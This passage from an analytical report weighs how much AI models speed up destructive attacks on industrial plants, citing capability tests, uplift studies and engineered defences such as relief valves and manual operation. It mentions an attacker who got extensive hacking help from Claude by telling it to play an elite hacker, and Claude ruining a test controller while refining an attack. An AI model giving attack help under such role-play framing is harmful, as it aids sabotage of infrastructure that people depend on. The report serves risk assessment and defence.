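Claude had a real controller to practise on, and it ruined the device when it later tried to improve the attack. In a plant, the same mistake could stop equipment and alert the staff, much as Triton's faulty code shut down the Saudi refinery. An attacker who only wanted disruption might not mind, since the attackers in Ukraine and Poland ruined control devices on purpose, but it could end the operation for one who wanted to stay hidden and manipulate the process.

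The task demanded a close understanding of the controller's software, but no knowledge of the machinery that such a controller might run.

Attackers also have to make sense of the data they collect. In October 2025 Dragos held a 48-hour industrial cybersecurity contest with 34 challenges and more than 1,000 teams. CAI, an AI system from the Spanish company Alias Robotics, solved 32 challenges, led during the eighth hour and finished sixth, even though its makers stopped it after 24 hours. The top three teams solved 33.

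Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI in OT*, report that CAI reached 10,000 points 37 per cent faster than the average of the top five human teams. The comparison is rather flattering, because one of those teams took more than 20 hours. Against the fastest of the five, the ratio of points per hour was:

1,846 / 1,789 ≈ 1.03

CAI was therefore about 3 per cent, or ten minutes, faster. It also used every available hint, and the published scores omit the point deductions for using hints. People fetched the challenges, submitted the answers and gave CAI some guidance. The researchers work for the company that makes CAI, but the scores come from the official leaderboard.

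Matching the best human teams is still impressive, but most of the challenges involved analysing evidence such as computer logs, recorded network traffic and suspicious programs. Defenders do this after an attack, and attackers do something similar with stolen data. Contest organisers make sure the files contain enough to solve each puzzle, whereas data stolen from a plant may not contain the answer an attacker needs. The contest also gave entrants no working process to control, so a wrong idea about the physics could do no harm.

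### Which requirements the tests measure

The tests cover an attacker's six needs very unevenly.

| Requirement | Best evidence from the tests | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| General engineering knowledge | At Booz Allen, a model recognised a protective relay as critical to safety | Whether it knew how the equipment behind the relay fails |
| Knowledge of the site | At Booz Allen, models identified equipment and connections without documents | Whether they could predict how the process would respond |
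| Access | Models took over Zero Energy and reached Booz Allen's control network | How they would do against staff who respond |
| Tools | Claude adapted an attack to a second controller with expert help | How much of that help a newer model would need |
| Testing | Forescout gave Claude a real controller to practise on | How an attacker without the hardware would manage |
| Timing | None | Whether a model could stay hidden until the process was in a vulnerable state |

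The evidence is strongest for access. All the ranges and the Booz Allen test required models to move through a network, and the models got much better at this during 2026. The defences missing from these tests also matter most for access, so a well-monitored plant would probably be harder to get through than the results suggest. The difference is smaller for the many small utilities that have nobody watching their networks.

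None of the tests is known to have required a model to work out what would permanently damage a process and then do it while the protections were working. Cooling Tower comes closest among the simulations and Booz Allen's factory among the physical tests, but in both a model could succeed largely by reaching the controls and issuing commands. The third question, whether AI can do the site-specific work, is therefore only partly answered. Models can find out what equipment a site has and how it is connected, but it is unknown whether they can work out how the process would behave under attack.

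This gives little support to the scarcity view, because the models did not try that work and fail. Cooling Tower also gives reason for caution. In April it might have seemed that AI could not handle an industrial range, but the obstacle lay elsewhere, and a model completed the range a month later. Supporters of the AI view can point to a moving robot arm, but they still need evidence that a model could choose a movement that wrecks something.

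The gap matters much less where equipment is easy to misuse, as it was at the water tanks and supermarkets. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues report that in an earlier exercise CAI gained enough access to a manufacturer's heat pumps to change their heating settings remotely. The tests are therefore fairly direct evidence about this kind of disruption, but only indirect evidence about the destruction of well-protected machinery.

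These tests also measure capability rather than uplift. To measure uplift, researchers would have to compare people attacking with a model's help and similar people attacking without it. AISI compared models with one another, and the contest compared an AI system with human teams. Forescout's specialists worked alongside Claude, but they could have done much of the work themselves, so the test shows little about what a beginner could achieve with Claude's help.

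Testing whether a model understands a process is harder than testing whether it can gain access, because the target has to be able to break. Few laboratories want to wreck a turbine for a test, and a simulated turbine fails only in the ways its designers included. Researchers could still learn a lot by asking models to predict how a simulated process will respond to a fault and comparing their answers with those of experienced engineers. The U.S. Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) describes Stormbreaker, a testbed the department developed with Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory to evaluate AI models in power systems and other OT. Stormbreaker could help answer the open part of the third question if its users score how well a model understands the power system, as well as whether it can reach the controls.

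## Which requirements AI could shorten

How much time AI saves an attacker depends on what the attacker lacks. Some of the six requirements for a destructive attack are mostly general information, which a model may have learned in training. Others are facts about one plant, which a model can use only if it has access to them. The rest are physical work, such as running equipment and watching what happens. A rough division follows.

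| Requirement | General information | Local information | Physical work |
|---|---|---|---|
| General engineering knowledge | Most of it | Very little | Some, because engineers learn partly by handling equipment |
| Knowledge of the site | How such plants are usually built | Most of it | Some |
| Access | Common weaknesses in networks | The plant's own network and defences | Decisive where the equipment has no outside connection |
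| Tools | Most of the programming | Details of the target equipment | Very little |
| Testing | Checking software for errors | What is installed and how staff have set it up | Most of it |
| Timing | Very little | The state of the process | Mostly waiting |

### From textbook knowledge to waiting

For someone with no general engineering knowledge, acquiring it is the requirement that AI shortens most. A model can explain much faster than a course can how a type of compressor works and why it fails. But engineers also learn by working with machines, and it is unclear how well a model can teach what they learn that way.

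Two biology studies suggest that how much AI helps novices depends on the task. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices worked on computer-based problems for up to 13 hours. Those with access to several LLMs did better on nearly all the tasks than those with only the internet, and they beat experts on several tests. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 153 novices worked in a real laboratory. Only 5.2 per cent of those with an LLM completed all the tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of those with the internet, and the difference was not statistically significant. Attacking an industrial plant falls between these two kinds of work, because the attacker works at a computer but has to predict what machinery will do.

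The time needed to learn about a particular site is harder to shorten. Booz Allen's test showed that models can quickly identify devices and how they are connected. They can also read large collections of engineering records much faster than a person. But records go out of date, and some of what matters may never have been written down, such as how the night shift reacts to a particular alarm. A model that lacks such a fact may supply a plausible guess, as one probably did for ZionSiphon's developers.

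Models did best at gaining access in the tests, but the obstacles vary from plant to plant, and some do not depend on how fast a model works. The controllers at Natanz had no internet connection, and Triton could alter the safety controllers at Petro Rabigh only because staff had left a physical key in the wrong position.

AI can greatly shorten the work of building attack tools, because they are mostly software. Claude adapted an attack to a second controller in about a working day, although it needed expert guidance. Attackers also need local details that programming skill can't supply. For example, the malware that Sandworm prepared for Ukraine in April 2022 contained the network details of eight substations.

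Of the six requirements, testing depends most on physical equipment. AI can find errors in code before a test and interpret the results afterwards, which may reduce the number of tests needed, but it can't make the equipment run faster. If a process takes two days to settle after a change, a full test of that change takes two days.

AI can also do little to shorten the wait for the right moment to attack. A model could monitor a plant's readings continuously, but if the process is vulnerable only twice a year, the attacker still has to wait. Attackers may also wait for a political moment. Sandworm seems to have been ready up to three weeks before it cut the power in October 2022, and better software would only have made it ready sooner.

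### Why the total falls less than its parts

Suppose that the stages of preparation follow one another, and that a stage which takes t months without AI becomes s times faster with it. The total time is then:

Total time = t₁/s₁ + t₂/s₂ + t₃/s₃ + …

In a hypothetical 24-month operation, AI makes studying the process four times faster and writing tools ten times faster. In the table's last row, it also cuts the time spent on access from six months to one.

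| Months needed | Access | Process study | Tools | Testing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 6 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 24 |
| Faster study and tools | 6 | 2 | 0.6 | 4 | 12.6 |
| Faster access as well | 1 | 2 | 0.6 | 4 | 7.6 |

In the second row, study and tools take 2.6 months instead of 14, which is more than five times faster. The whole operation is less than twice as fast, because access and testing take as long as before. Even if AI reduced study and tools to nothing, the attackers would still need ten months. This is an example of Amdahl's law in computer science, which holds that the part of a job that isn't sped up limits the gain from speeding up the rest.

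Shortening the slow stages therefore saves the most time. Once the study takes only two months, further progress in explaining industrial processes can save at most two more months, whereas faster access saves five. Testing then makes up more than half of the remaining time.

These numbers are only illustrative, and real stages may overlap. If the attackers write their tools while they study the process, only the longer of the two stages counts:

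Without AI: 6 + 8 + 4 = 18 months

With faster study and tools: 6 + 2 + 4 = 12 months

Building the tools faster would not save any time here on its own, because the study would still take eight months. Shortening only the study would save two months, because the attackers would then have to wait for the tools. An improvement in one ability can therefore seem to make little difference until another improves too.

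The chance of success behaves differently from the time. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, treat an attack as a series of steps that must all succeed, so they multiply the chances:

Chance of success = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × …

Say that four steps have chances of 0.5, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.2. The attack as a whole succeeds one time in a hundred:

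0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.01

If AI raises the chance of success at one of the weak steps from 0.2 to 0.8, the attack becomes four times as likely to succeed, even if the other three steps get no easier. AI could therefore make success much more likely while saving only a modest amount of time. Someone assessing the risk needs to estimate both effects, because a study that measures only the time saved could miss most of the change.

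### Can simulation replace rehearsal?

If testing is the slowest stage left, much depends on whether a simulation can replace real equipment. Engineers already use simulations to look for dangers in their own plants. For example, ICSFlux, a recent defensive tool, searches for ways an industrial process could reach an unsafe state so that its owner can prevent them.

Georgia Tech's *ICSFlux* describes a fuzzer, a tool that automatically tries many inputs to see whether any cause a failure. Most fuzzers track how much of the software they have exercised, but ICSFlux measures how close the physical process is to an unsafe limit and concentrates its search there. It uses only commands that an operator is normally allowed to give.

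The researchers tested it on 11 programmable controllers in six sectors: chemicals, water treatment, power grids, aircraft, desalination and waste processing. It found twenty genuine safety violations. In a simulated chemical plant, permitted commands took a reactor from normal operation past its pressure limit until it exploded. Tighter safety margins did not fully solve the problem, because the controller's reactions to small changes could still make the pressure overshoot.

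ICSFlux worked in all six sectors without being rebuilt and without information about the controllers' internals, and it cut the search space by about half. It still required knowledge of each process, because physics and safety limits differ from one process to another. *ICSFlux Accepted to IEEE SP 2026* (Oygenblik, 2026) describes the method as relying on physical models, and a tool can't measure the distance to an unsafe limit unless that limit is known.

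This gives an advantage to the plant's owner, who has the design documents and can compare the simulation with the real process. An outsider would have to understand the process before a search could produce reliable results. ICSFlux is therefore evidence that computers can do much of the searching once someone has described the process, but not that a model can work out that description for an unfamiliar plant.

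The learned model of a water-treatment testbed that Cary and Cebul describe came a little closer to that. Researchers used it to find 27 attacks that overflowed a simulated tank, and further tests showed that such attacks also worked on the testbed. But the testbed was small, the researchers had its data, and it had no mechanical protections that work without a computer.

Other testbeds have a similar gap. *RISK* (2026) presents a tool for auditing plants for situations that operators would notice too late to recover from, and evaluates it on a model factory, a chemical process and a water-treatment plant. None of the three had an independently engineered safety system. Such a test can show that the ordinary controls would let a process become dangerous, but not whether the machinery would then break, because that also depends on the missing safety systems.

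A simulation is also a weak rehearsal because it contains the attackers' own mistakes. If they believe that a valve closes in ten seconds when it really closes in two, they will use the wrong figure in both the attack and the simulation, and the rehearsal will go well. They would discover the error only on the real valve. Triton's developers had a related problem, since the fault in their attack may have appeared only when a real controller compared its processors.

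Simulation could still save time by ruling out bad ideas early, leaving fewer tests for real equipment. It is a better substitute for those tests where the process is simple and a rough result is good enough. It would probably not have been enough for the hidden, carefully limited damage that Stuxnet's makers wanted, and Langner thinks they must have rehearsed on a working centrifuge cascade.

### States, criminals and activists

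An attacker who already has engineers gains less from a new source of engineering knowledge. Imagine a state group that has attacked similar plants before. It needs the same six months for access and four for testing as the newcomer in the 24-month case, but only four to study the process and two for tools. The same speed-ups give:

Without AI: 6 + 4 + 2 + 4 = 16 months

With AI: 6 + 1 + 0.2 + 4 = 11.2 months

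The state saves 30 per cent of its time and the newcomer almost half. But this comparison assumes that the newcomer could have finished without AI, and many criminals and activists could not have. AI may let them complete a stage they otherwise couldn't, which the percentage of time saved doesn't measure. They may also have no equipment to test on, in which case studying faster only gets them sooner to a testing stage they can't complete.

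*The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in January 2024, forecast how much AI would help three types of attacker over two years. The NCSC expected unskilled attackers to gain most in deceiving people and moderately in making tools, in both cases “from low base”. It expected AI to give states minimal help in moving through a network after a break-in, and unskilled attackers none.

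NCSC still thought in May 2025 that only highly capable states would be able to use AI's full potential. Its assessment, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, said that novices would get help mainly with opportunistic information gathering and disruption, and that fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely before 2027. That last forecast has since proved wrong, at least on test networks, where GPT-6.2 Astra took over a hardened network without human help.

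Early evidence from competitions also suggested that AI mainly helps people who are already skilled. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports on a three-day contest with 1,078 teams, 120 of which used AI agents. AI brought sizeable gains for experienced teams and weaker results for less skilled ones. The comparison was not controlled, so the teams with AI may have differed from the others in other ways. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) provides a possible explanation, which is that experts gave the models more technical detail, while novices wrote poor prompts that led to errors and failed tasks.

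This advantage may be shrinking. The research organisation RAND ran a randomised trial for AISI with 157 participants between September 2025 and January 2026. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes it as a study of lower-skilled attackers. The participants struggled even with AI, and the uplift was not statistically significant. A few months later, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) found in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that the models of April 2026 made offensive cyber abilities much more widely available, even to people without special expertise.

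The two findings are compatible if the newer agents depend less on their users. Giving an agent a goal and leaving it to work takes less skill than asking a chatbot the right questions. The computer-based biology study is consistent with this, because LLMs working alone often did better than novices working with their help.

All this evidence on novices concerns hacking or biology, and they may fare worse at industrial sabotage. An agent that breaks into a computer usually finds out at once whether it has succeeded, but an error in a prediction about a boiler may not show until the attack fails. An engineer might notice the error, and a state might catch it in a test, but a novice would probably have to trust the model.

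Murray and colleagues tried to estimate AI's effect in nine types of attack, and found that it didn't consistently help either weak or strong attackers more. This is limited evidence about industrial plants, because their two infrastructure scenarios involve the same type of capable, well-resourced attacker and differ only in the size of the facility. They excluded amateurs as unrealistic, but since 2024 activists have overflowed water tanks and opened a dam's floodgates.

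The numbers are also uncertain. For eight of the nine scenarios, the estimates of AI's effect came from an LLM simulating five security experts, with one human expert checking for implausible values. Human experts also estimated one ransomware scenario, and their estimates of uplift were far higher than the LLM's. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions.

AI probably helps criminals and activists more than it helps states to disrupt poorly protected equipment. States probably gain more from it in planned destructive attacks, because they are more likely to have what AI does not supply, including test equipment, engineers who can check its answers, and time to wait.

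### Speed and scale

Some security specialists would say that preparation time for one plant is the wrong thing to measure, because an attacker who can try thousands of poorly protected sites at once doesn't need to be quick, or even competent, at any one of them. *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, RUSI's account of a speech by the head of the NCSC, reports the centre's assessment that by 2028 attackers will probably use AI to exploit known weaknesses in old technology at scale across critical infrastructure. Doc McConnell, the former US official who expects mainly ordinary attacks, told Alspach that AI could put more utilities within attackers' reach.

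Whether AI helps with scale depends on how much of the work attackers must repeat:

Work for n sites = shared work + n × local work

Recall the invented group that spends eight months learning and building tools, and then four months on each company it targets. Ten companies would take it 48 months:

8 + (10 × 4) = 48

If AI made the local work ten times faster, they would take 12:

8 + (10 × 0.4) = 12

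The time would fall by only 30 per cent for one site, from 12 months to 8.4, but by 75 per cent for ten. An attacker could also run many copies of a model at once, whereas a group with three engineers can study only a few plants at a time. Faster local work would therefore matter most to someone planning attacks on many plants.

But sites differ, and the evidence that AI can do site-specific work is the weakest. Cary and Cebul thought that the variety of industrial systems might limit reusable attacks to disruption rather than destruction. They note that 18,000 other locations used the type of safety device that Triton attacked, but plants with the same controller may have different furnaces, piping and relief valves.

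Murray and colleagues' estimates show a similar difference between attempts and successes. As AI improved in their scenarios, the number of attackers targeting large facilities rose relative to those targeting small ones, but successful attacks increased less on large facilities than on small ones. The estimates came from an LLM, so they illustrate the argument more than they provide evidence for it.

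Large campaigns also attract attention. The FBI and EPA issued a national warning four days after the late-July attacks on American waterworks began. Four days is plenty of time for an attacker who only wants to lock operators out. An attacker who needs months inside each plant to prepare lasting damage would run a greater risk with each added site, because discovery at one could alert the rest.

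The objection is therefore strong for disruption, especially where sites are alike, as the waterworks and supermarkets were. Scale would become the greater worry for destroying protected machinery if models learned to do the local work reliably.

### What an uplift study would have to measure

No published uplift study deals with industrial attacks. Researchers could run one safely on a fictional plant in a closed laboratory.

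Attackers lack different skills, so a study would need at least three groups: people with neither hacking nor process engineering skills, experienced hackers who have never worked in industry, and process engineers who can't hack. Testing only novices would reveal little about state attackers, and testing only hackers would make it hard to separate the effects of their computer skills from those of their understanding of machinery. Within each group, participants should be randomly assigned to work with or without the AI. Those without it should have the internet and ordinary reference books, since real attackers have those. A separate test of the AI working alone would show whether the people were adding anything.

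*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) suggests measuring how long a task takes, how often it succeeds, how much skill it still requires, and how easily the AI can repeat it on other targets. It recommends concentrating on the stages that hold attackers up most. For industrial plants, researchers should record these measures separately for each requirement, because a single overall score could rise if participants wrote software faster but understood the process no better.

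Process knowledge would need its own test. The prediction exercise suggested earlier for models would also work for people, if it covered what the plant's safety system and staff would do. The researchers should also ask participants how confident they are, because an AI that makes people more certain of wrong answers would lead to more failed attacks. Giving some participants complete records and others partial ones would show how much a model's help depends on local information.

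The study would also need enough participants to detect a moderate effect. In the laboratory biology trial, the completion rates correspond to four people finishing with an LLM and five without, too few to rule out a moderate effect in either direction. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in success from 5 to 15 per cent, researchers would need about 280 people, split equally between the two arms. Finding that many process engineers would be difficult. Scoring each stage, instead of only complete success, would get more information from fewer people.

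Finally, researchers would have to repeat the study as models improve, because newer models overtook RAND's trial within months.

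## Protections that do not depend on the attacker's ignorance

Even without knowing how much AI has taught attackers, a plant's owner can prepare for ones who understand the plant. Some protections work as well against an expert as against a beginner, because they contain no software to alter or because no outside command can reach them. These protections are the main way to prevent damage once engineering knowledge is easy to get.

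### Protections that a command cannot change

A spring holds a relief valve shut until the pressure beneath the valve is high enough to push it open and release gas or liquid. In a mechanical trip on a steam turbine, a spring-loaded weight moves outward if the shaft turns too fast and releases a catch that shuts off the steam. A hardwired limit is a switch in the circuit that powers a machine, so it can stop a pump even while the controller is signaling the pump to run. A one-way network link has a transmitter at the plant's end and only a receiver at the other, so readings can leave but nothing can come back. Unlike these devices, a safety instrumented system depends on software.

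| Protection | What it stops | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Relief valve | Bursting from excess pressure | Corrosion, blockage, a valve too small for the flow, or a danger other than pressure |
| Mechanical trip | One dangerous condition, such as overspeed | Parts that stick because nobody has tested them |
| Hardwired limit | A machine running past a fixed point | A switch that staff bypassed for maintenance and forgot to restore |
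| One-way network link | Commands arriving over that link | Malware on a laptop or USB stick, or a second connection that nobody recorded |
| Separate safety system | Dangerous combinations that simpler devices can't recognise | Intruders who reach its controllers and alter the software |

Most of these devices respond to a single condition. A relief valve, for instance, would not have protected the Natanz centrifuges from changes in rotor speed. Safety systems cover more conditions because they are programmable, but intruders can also alter that programming. Triton's attackers altered one such system, and a self-check happened to shut the plant down safely.

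The refinery still lost days of production to that shutdown. Protections of this kind often limit an attack to disruption when it would otherwise have caused destruction. That is worthwhile at a refinery, but it is little help to an owner whose main worry is lost output.

Ginter and colleagues recommend one-way links, which the company behind their report sells, and call many hardware protections "unhackable". The word describes the link more accurately than the plant behind it, since Stuxnet entered a plant that had no internet connection. British guidance offers more independent support for separating networks, which it treats as a key part of OT security rather than a way to compensate for other weaknesses. SANS says that the same intrusions took longer and were easier to notice and contain in plants with well-designed networks. The delay helps only if someone is monitoring the network.

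Even a purely mechanical device depends on the calculations used to design it. Engineers relied on slide rules until digital calculators arrived in the 1970s, according to *Restoring Trust*, a book chapter on engineering and cyber sabotage. Today they use software, and fast16 was built to corrupt this kind of calculation. No attacker is known to have caused engineers to fit the wrong relief valve, but an independent check of the most important calculations would guard against both sabotage and honest mistakes.

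### Starting from the worst outcome

Control Global's *Engineering and network security* argues that organisations should try to prevent attacks and also plan to limit the consequences of any that succeed. It says they neglect this planning because engineering and cybersecurity are poorly integrated. Cyber-informed engineering tries to join the two by having engineers consider attacks while they design a plant. Idaho National Laboratory's *CIE Principle Notes Workbook* (2025) first asks which functions a system must keep performing and which outcomes it must prevent, then which controls would close off attacks or reduce the damage.

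The laboratory also developed a more intensive method, consequence-driven, cyber-informed engineering (CCE), which it applies to organisations whose services matter to national security. CCE assumes that a skilled and determined intruder will get into the network. Oberhaus (2025), in *Consequence-driven Cyber-informed engineering*, an article published by the laboratory, describes four steps:

1. Choose the operations that must not fail, and the attacks that could make them fail.
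2. Map the equipment, suppliers and other systems on which those operations depend.
3. Work out how an attacker would cause the worst outcome, including where they would have to act and what they would need to know.
4. Remove or interrupt the digital paths that would let them do it.

The third step amounts to listing the process knowledge an attacker would need. An owner could use the list to decide which documents to guard, but the method doesn't rely on keeping them secret.

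CCE began in 2016 with $300,000, and the utility Florida Power and Light was the first to try it. Oberhaus calls the trial a success but does not say how much it reduced the risk. More recently, the laboratory and a large natural gas company studied how an attacker could interrupt enough gas to affect power stations. They examined thousands of miles of pipeline and narrowed the problem to a handful of compressor stations and digital devices that needed better security.

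Knowing where to spend money is valuable, but better security for a compressor station does not make it safe to lose control of. Peterson (2021), the security specialist who later helped to launch the incident score, liked much of the method but was disappointed that reducing consequences was not its main purpose. Idaho National Laboratory's *Consequence-driven Cyber-informed Engineering* (2021) promises "specific engineering solutions—not just cyber controls", but the method's fourth step is about digital paths, so Peterson's criticism seems fair. An owner who expects knowledgeable attackers should ask whether each recommendation would still work after the attackers had taken over the controls.

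### A tank that cannot overfill

A town's water tank is a simple case. Say that it holds 100 cubic metres, that the controller normally keeps it at 80, and that the pump can add 60 an hour. If an intruder leaves the pump running while nobody is using water, the tank is full in a third of an hour:

20 / 60 = 1/3

An alarm on the operator display may not help, because the intruder may control the display too. The designer therefore adds two protections that the controller can't influence. A float switch cuts the power to the pump when the tank reaches 90 cubic metres. If the switch fails, an overflow pipe carries the surplus to a safe drain. For this to work:

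Capacity of overflow pipe ≥ greatest possible inflow

If the site has a second, standby pump of the same size and the controller can start both, the pipe must carry 120 cubic metres an hour, even if the operators never run the two together. An engineer thinking only of accidents might size it for one pump. Idaho National Laboratory warns that traditional hazard analysis often misses cyber threats, and recommends adding questions about them to the safety reviews that plants already conduct, which costs much less than starting a separate process.

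Suppose, with invented numbers, that the float switch fails one time in 50 and the overflow pipe one time in 100. The designer should count the controller's failure as certain, because the attacker is causing it:

1 × 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002

About one attack in 5,000 would flood the site. If the designer had instead programmed the cut-off into the same controller, the attacker could disable that as well:

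1 × 1 × 0.01 = 0.01

One attack in 100 would now succeed, fifty times as many. The calculation assumes that the switch and the pipe fail independently. A crew that never tests the switch may never clear the pipe either, so the design includes regular inspection.

The intruder can still switch off the pump and leave the town short of water, so the town also needs someone who can run the pump by hand.

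### Running the plant by hand

After the Ukrainian blackout of December 2015, crews restored power within hours by going to the substations and closing the breakers by hand. The attackers had studied the companies at length but could not stop workers from operating the breakers that way.

This worked because the breakers had manual controls and the companies had people who could use them. Many waterworks can also be run by hand, and several Minnesota towns ran equipment that way in July 2026. Staff can't replace controllers that adjust a process many times a second, so the safe response in those cases is to shut the process down.

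Automation can also remove the option of working manually. Ginter and colleagues describe attacks in 2025 on the Russian systems that track animal products. Some meat-packing plants switched to printed certificates, but others were too automated to do so, and processing stopped for days.

*CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (Zorz, 2026) reports on a SANS survey of 696 people working in industrial security. Only 15 per cent said their critical processes could run safely by hand for more than 48 hours without central control. Another 34 per cent said they were partially capable, and 40 per cent did not know. In a separate survey, every security executive who answered expected production to continue even if attackers fully compromised the company's IT.

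Hinton (2026), in *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?*, points out that the two surveys asked different questions and that SANS does not say how many executives replied, so the contrast between confident executives and doubtful staff is weaker than it looks. Seven security vendors sponsored the survey, but their interest in selling products does not easily explain the large share of "don't know" answers, which suggests that many sites have never tried running by hand.

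Even 48 hours may not be enough. In 31 per cent of the ransomware incidents in the survey, the site or one of its systems was down for eight to 30 days, and in another 11 per cent the outage lasted one to three months. Longer manual operation takes more trained people, and 68 per cent of respondents said that losing one or two key individuals would delay their response or put it at severe risk.

Drills cost less than new equipment, but only 58 per cent of the executives' incident drills required plant managers and frontline operators to take part, while 83 per cent required office IT security staff. Among organisations that test their plans every year and include control systems in them, Hinton reports that 46 per cent expect to restore their most critical site within a day, compared with 27 per cent of all respondents. These are expectations rather than measured recoveries, and organisations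 that hold drills may also be better run in other ways.

Manual operation mainly shortens disruption. It prevents destruction only if staff notice the problem in time, and a false display can hide it from them.

### Old equipment and small utilities

Cost and old equipment explain much of why plants lack these protections, even though they are well understood. The OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, published on 17 November 2026, argues that keeping essential services running through an attack should be a central aim of American AI policy. It draws on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants and makes 18 recommendations to Congress and the administration. These include protecting old equipment that cannot be patched and improving funding for operators with few resources, according to The IT Nerd's *New report urges stronger OT security* (2026).

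Claroty, Forescout, Honeywell, Nozomi Networks and Tenable founded the OT Cyber Coalition, which describes itself as a group of leading cybersecurity vendors. Such companies stand to gain from some of the recommendations, particularly the wider use of AI-based defences. The coalition also cites the 15 per cent figure from the SANS survey, which Claroty helped to sponsor. Its call for funding is easier to accept, because a town with a few thousand customers has few people to share the cost of new controls.

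John Strand, the owner of Black Hills Information Security, thinks the coalition's advice is excellent but 15 or 20 years late. He says that operators can't easily replace many old systems, and can't even isolate some of them from the rest of the network without serious trouble. Moving to another automation vendor is also slow, and 42 per cent of respondents to the SANS survey said it would take one to three years.

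Engineered protections avoid part of this difficulty. Engineers can add a float switch without replacing the old controller, and the *CIE Engineered System Analysis Process Guide* covers retrofits to existing systems as well as new designs. But installing a device may require stopping the process, which some plants can seldom do.

Most small utilities also cannot afford expert studies. CCE has received more than $40 million in federal funding since 2018, and the laboratory has carried out more than 35 training and security engagements with major utilities and defence sites. That is roughly $1.1 million per engagement, although the money also paid for other work. Small utilities would need standard designs they can copy, and the public database of engineered controls that Ginter and colleagues describe is a step towards providing them.

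Some improvements cost little but need someone to take responsibility for them. In *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules* (Greig, 2026), Dave Williams of the security firm Elisity explains that a facilities team usually owns the cooling and power equipment while the chief information officer owns the network. A government audit found that only seven of 22 federal agencies had fully met a requirement to list their networked OT and similar devices, about two years after the deadline. The same gap in responsibility may help explain why water controllers with default passwords were still on the internet in 2026.

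Regulation might limit the consequences of attacks rather than the number of break-ins. Christopher (2025), in *State of ICS/OT Security 2025*, reports that regulated sites had about as many incidents as others but roughly half the financial losses and safety impacts. However, only 22 per cent of the 330 respondents had an incident, and only 8 per cent of those incidents, or about six, posed a risk to safety or reliability, which is far too few to establish a difference.

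### Restricting the models

AI companies can intervene before an attacker reaches any plant. They can train a model to refuse requests that look like attacks, monitor how customers use it and ban those who misuse it, or reserve the most capable versions for people they have vetted.

Refusals have the widest reach, because one change to a model affects everyone who uses it. But the Monterrey attacker got extensive help after telling Claude to play an elite hacker. And as Narayanan and Kapoor's argument implies, a model often can't distinguish a maintenance engineer from a saboteur. Requests to break into someone's network are easier to recognise as harmful than questions about why compressors fail, so refusals are better suited to limiting help with access and tools than to keeping general engineering knowledge scarce, much of which is in textbooks.

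By monitoring how their models are used, AI companies can detect a pattern that no single question would reveal. Anthropic banned the accounts involved in the Monterrey attack, but the attacker had also used OpenAI's models, so companies would have to share what they see to follow such a campaign. They can't monitor a model that someone has downloaded and runs privately.

Vetted access keeps strong models available for defence, and the experts Alspach interviewed expect AI to help protect equipment that has long been hard to secure. A large power company could probably pass the checks easily, but a village waterworks, which may need the help more, might not know it could apply.

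The combined effect of these measures is hard to estimate. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards off, so the results don't show what those safeguards would prevent. States may also be able to use their own models. Restrictions probably hinder criminals and activists most, but those groups have mostly harmed exposed equipment that takes little knowledge to disrupt.

A relief valve protects a plant against any attacker, with or without AI, and against insiders and accidents. Better AI models don't make it obsolete, but every site needs its own, and it covers only the dangers its designers thought of. Restricting an AI model can take a company only days and protect thousands of plants that will never hire a security specialist, along with hospitals and banks, but the benefit lasts only until attackers can get similar help elsewhere.

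### Buying time for slow plants

That temporary benefit could still be worth having while owners improve their plants. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 10,000 plants lack engineered protections and that owners fix 1,000 a year. If AI makes attack knowledge cheap today, the number of unprotected plants falls steadily to zero over ten years. The total exposure, counting one unprotected plant for one year as a plant-year, is:

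10,000 × 10 / 2 = 50,000 plant-years

If restrictions delay the cheap knowledge by two years, only 8,000 plants are still unprotected when it arrives, and owners need eight more years to finish:

8,000 × 8 / 2 = 32,000 plant-years

A two-year delay removes 36 per cent of the exposure. If owners fixed only 200 plants a year, the same delay would reduce the total from 250,000 plant-years to 230,400, or by about 8 per cent. The delay would avoid a similar number of plant-years in both cases, but far more exposure would remain afterwards at the slower rate.

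In practice, restrictions let some information through, so knowledge would become easier to obtain gradually rather than on a particular date. A delay could also make the problem seem less urgent and slow the repairs. Strand's complaint that plants needed this advice 15 or 20 years ago is a reason to take that risk seriously, because many owners have already had a long time to act. The argument for delay is therefore strongest if governments use the time to fund repairs at small utilities and set deadlines for finishing them.
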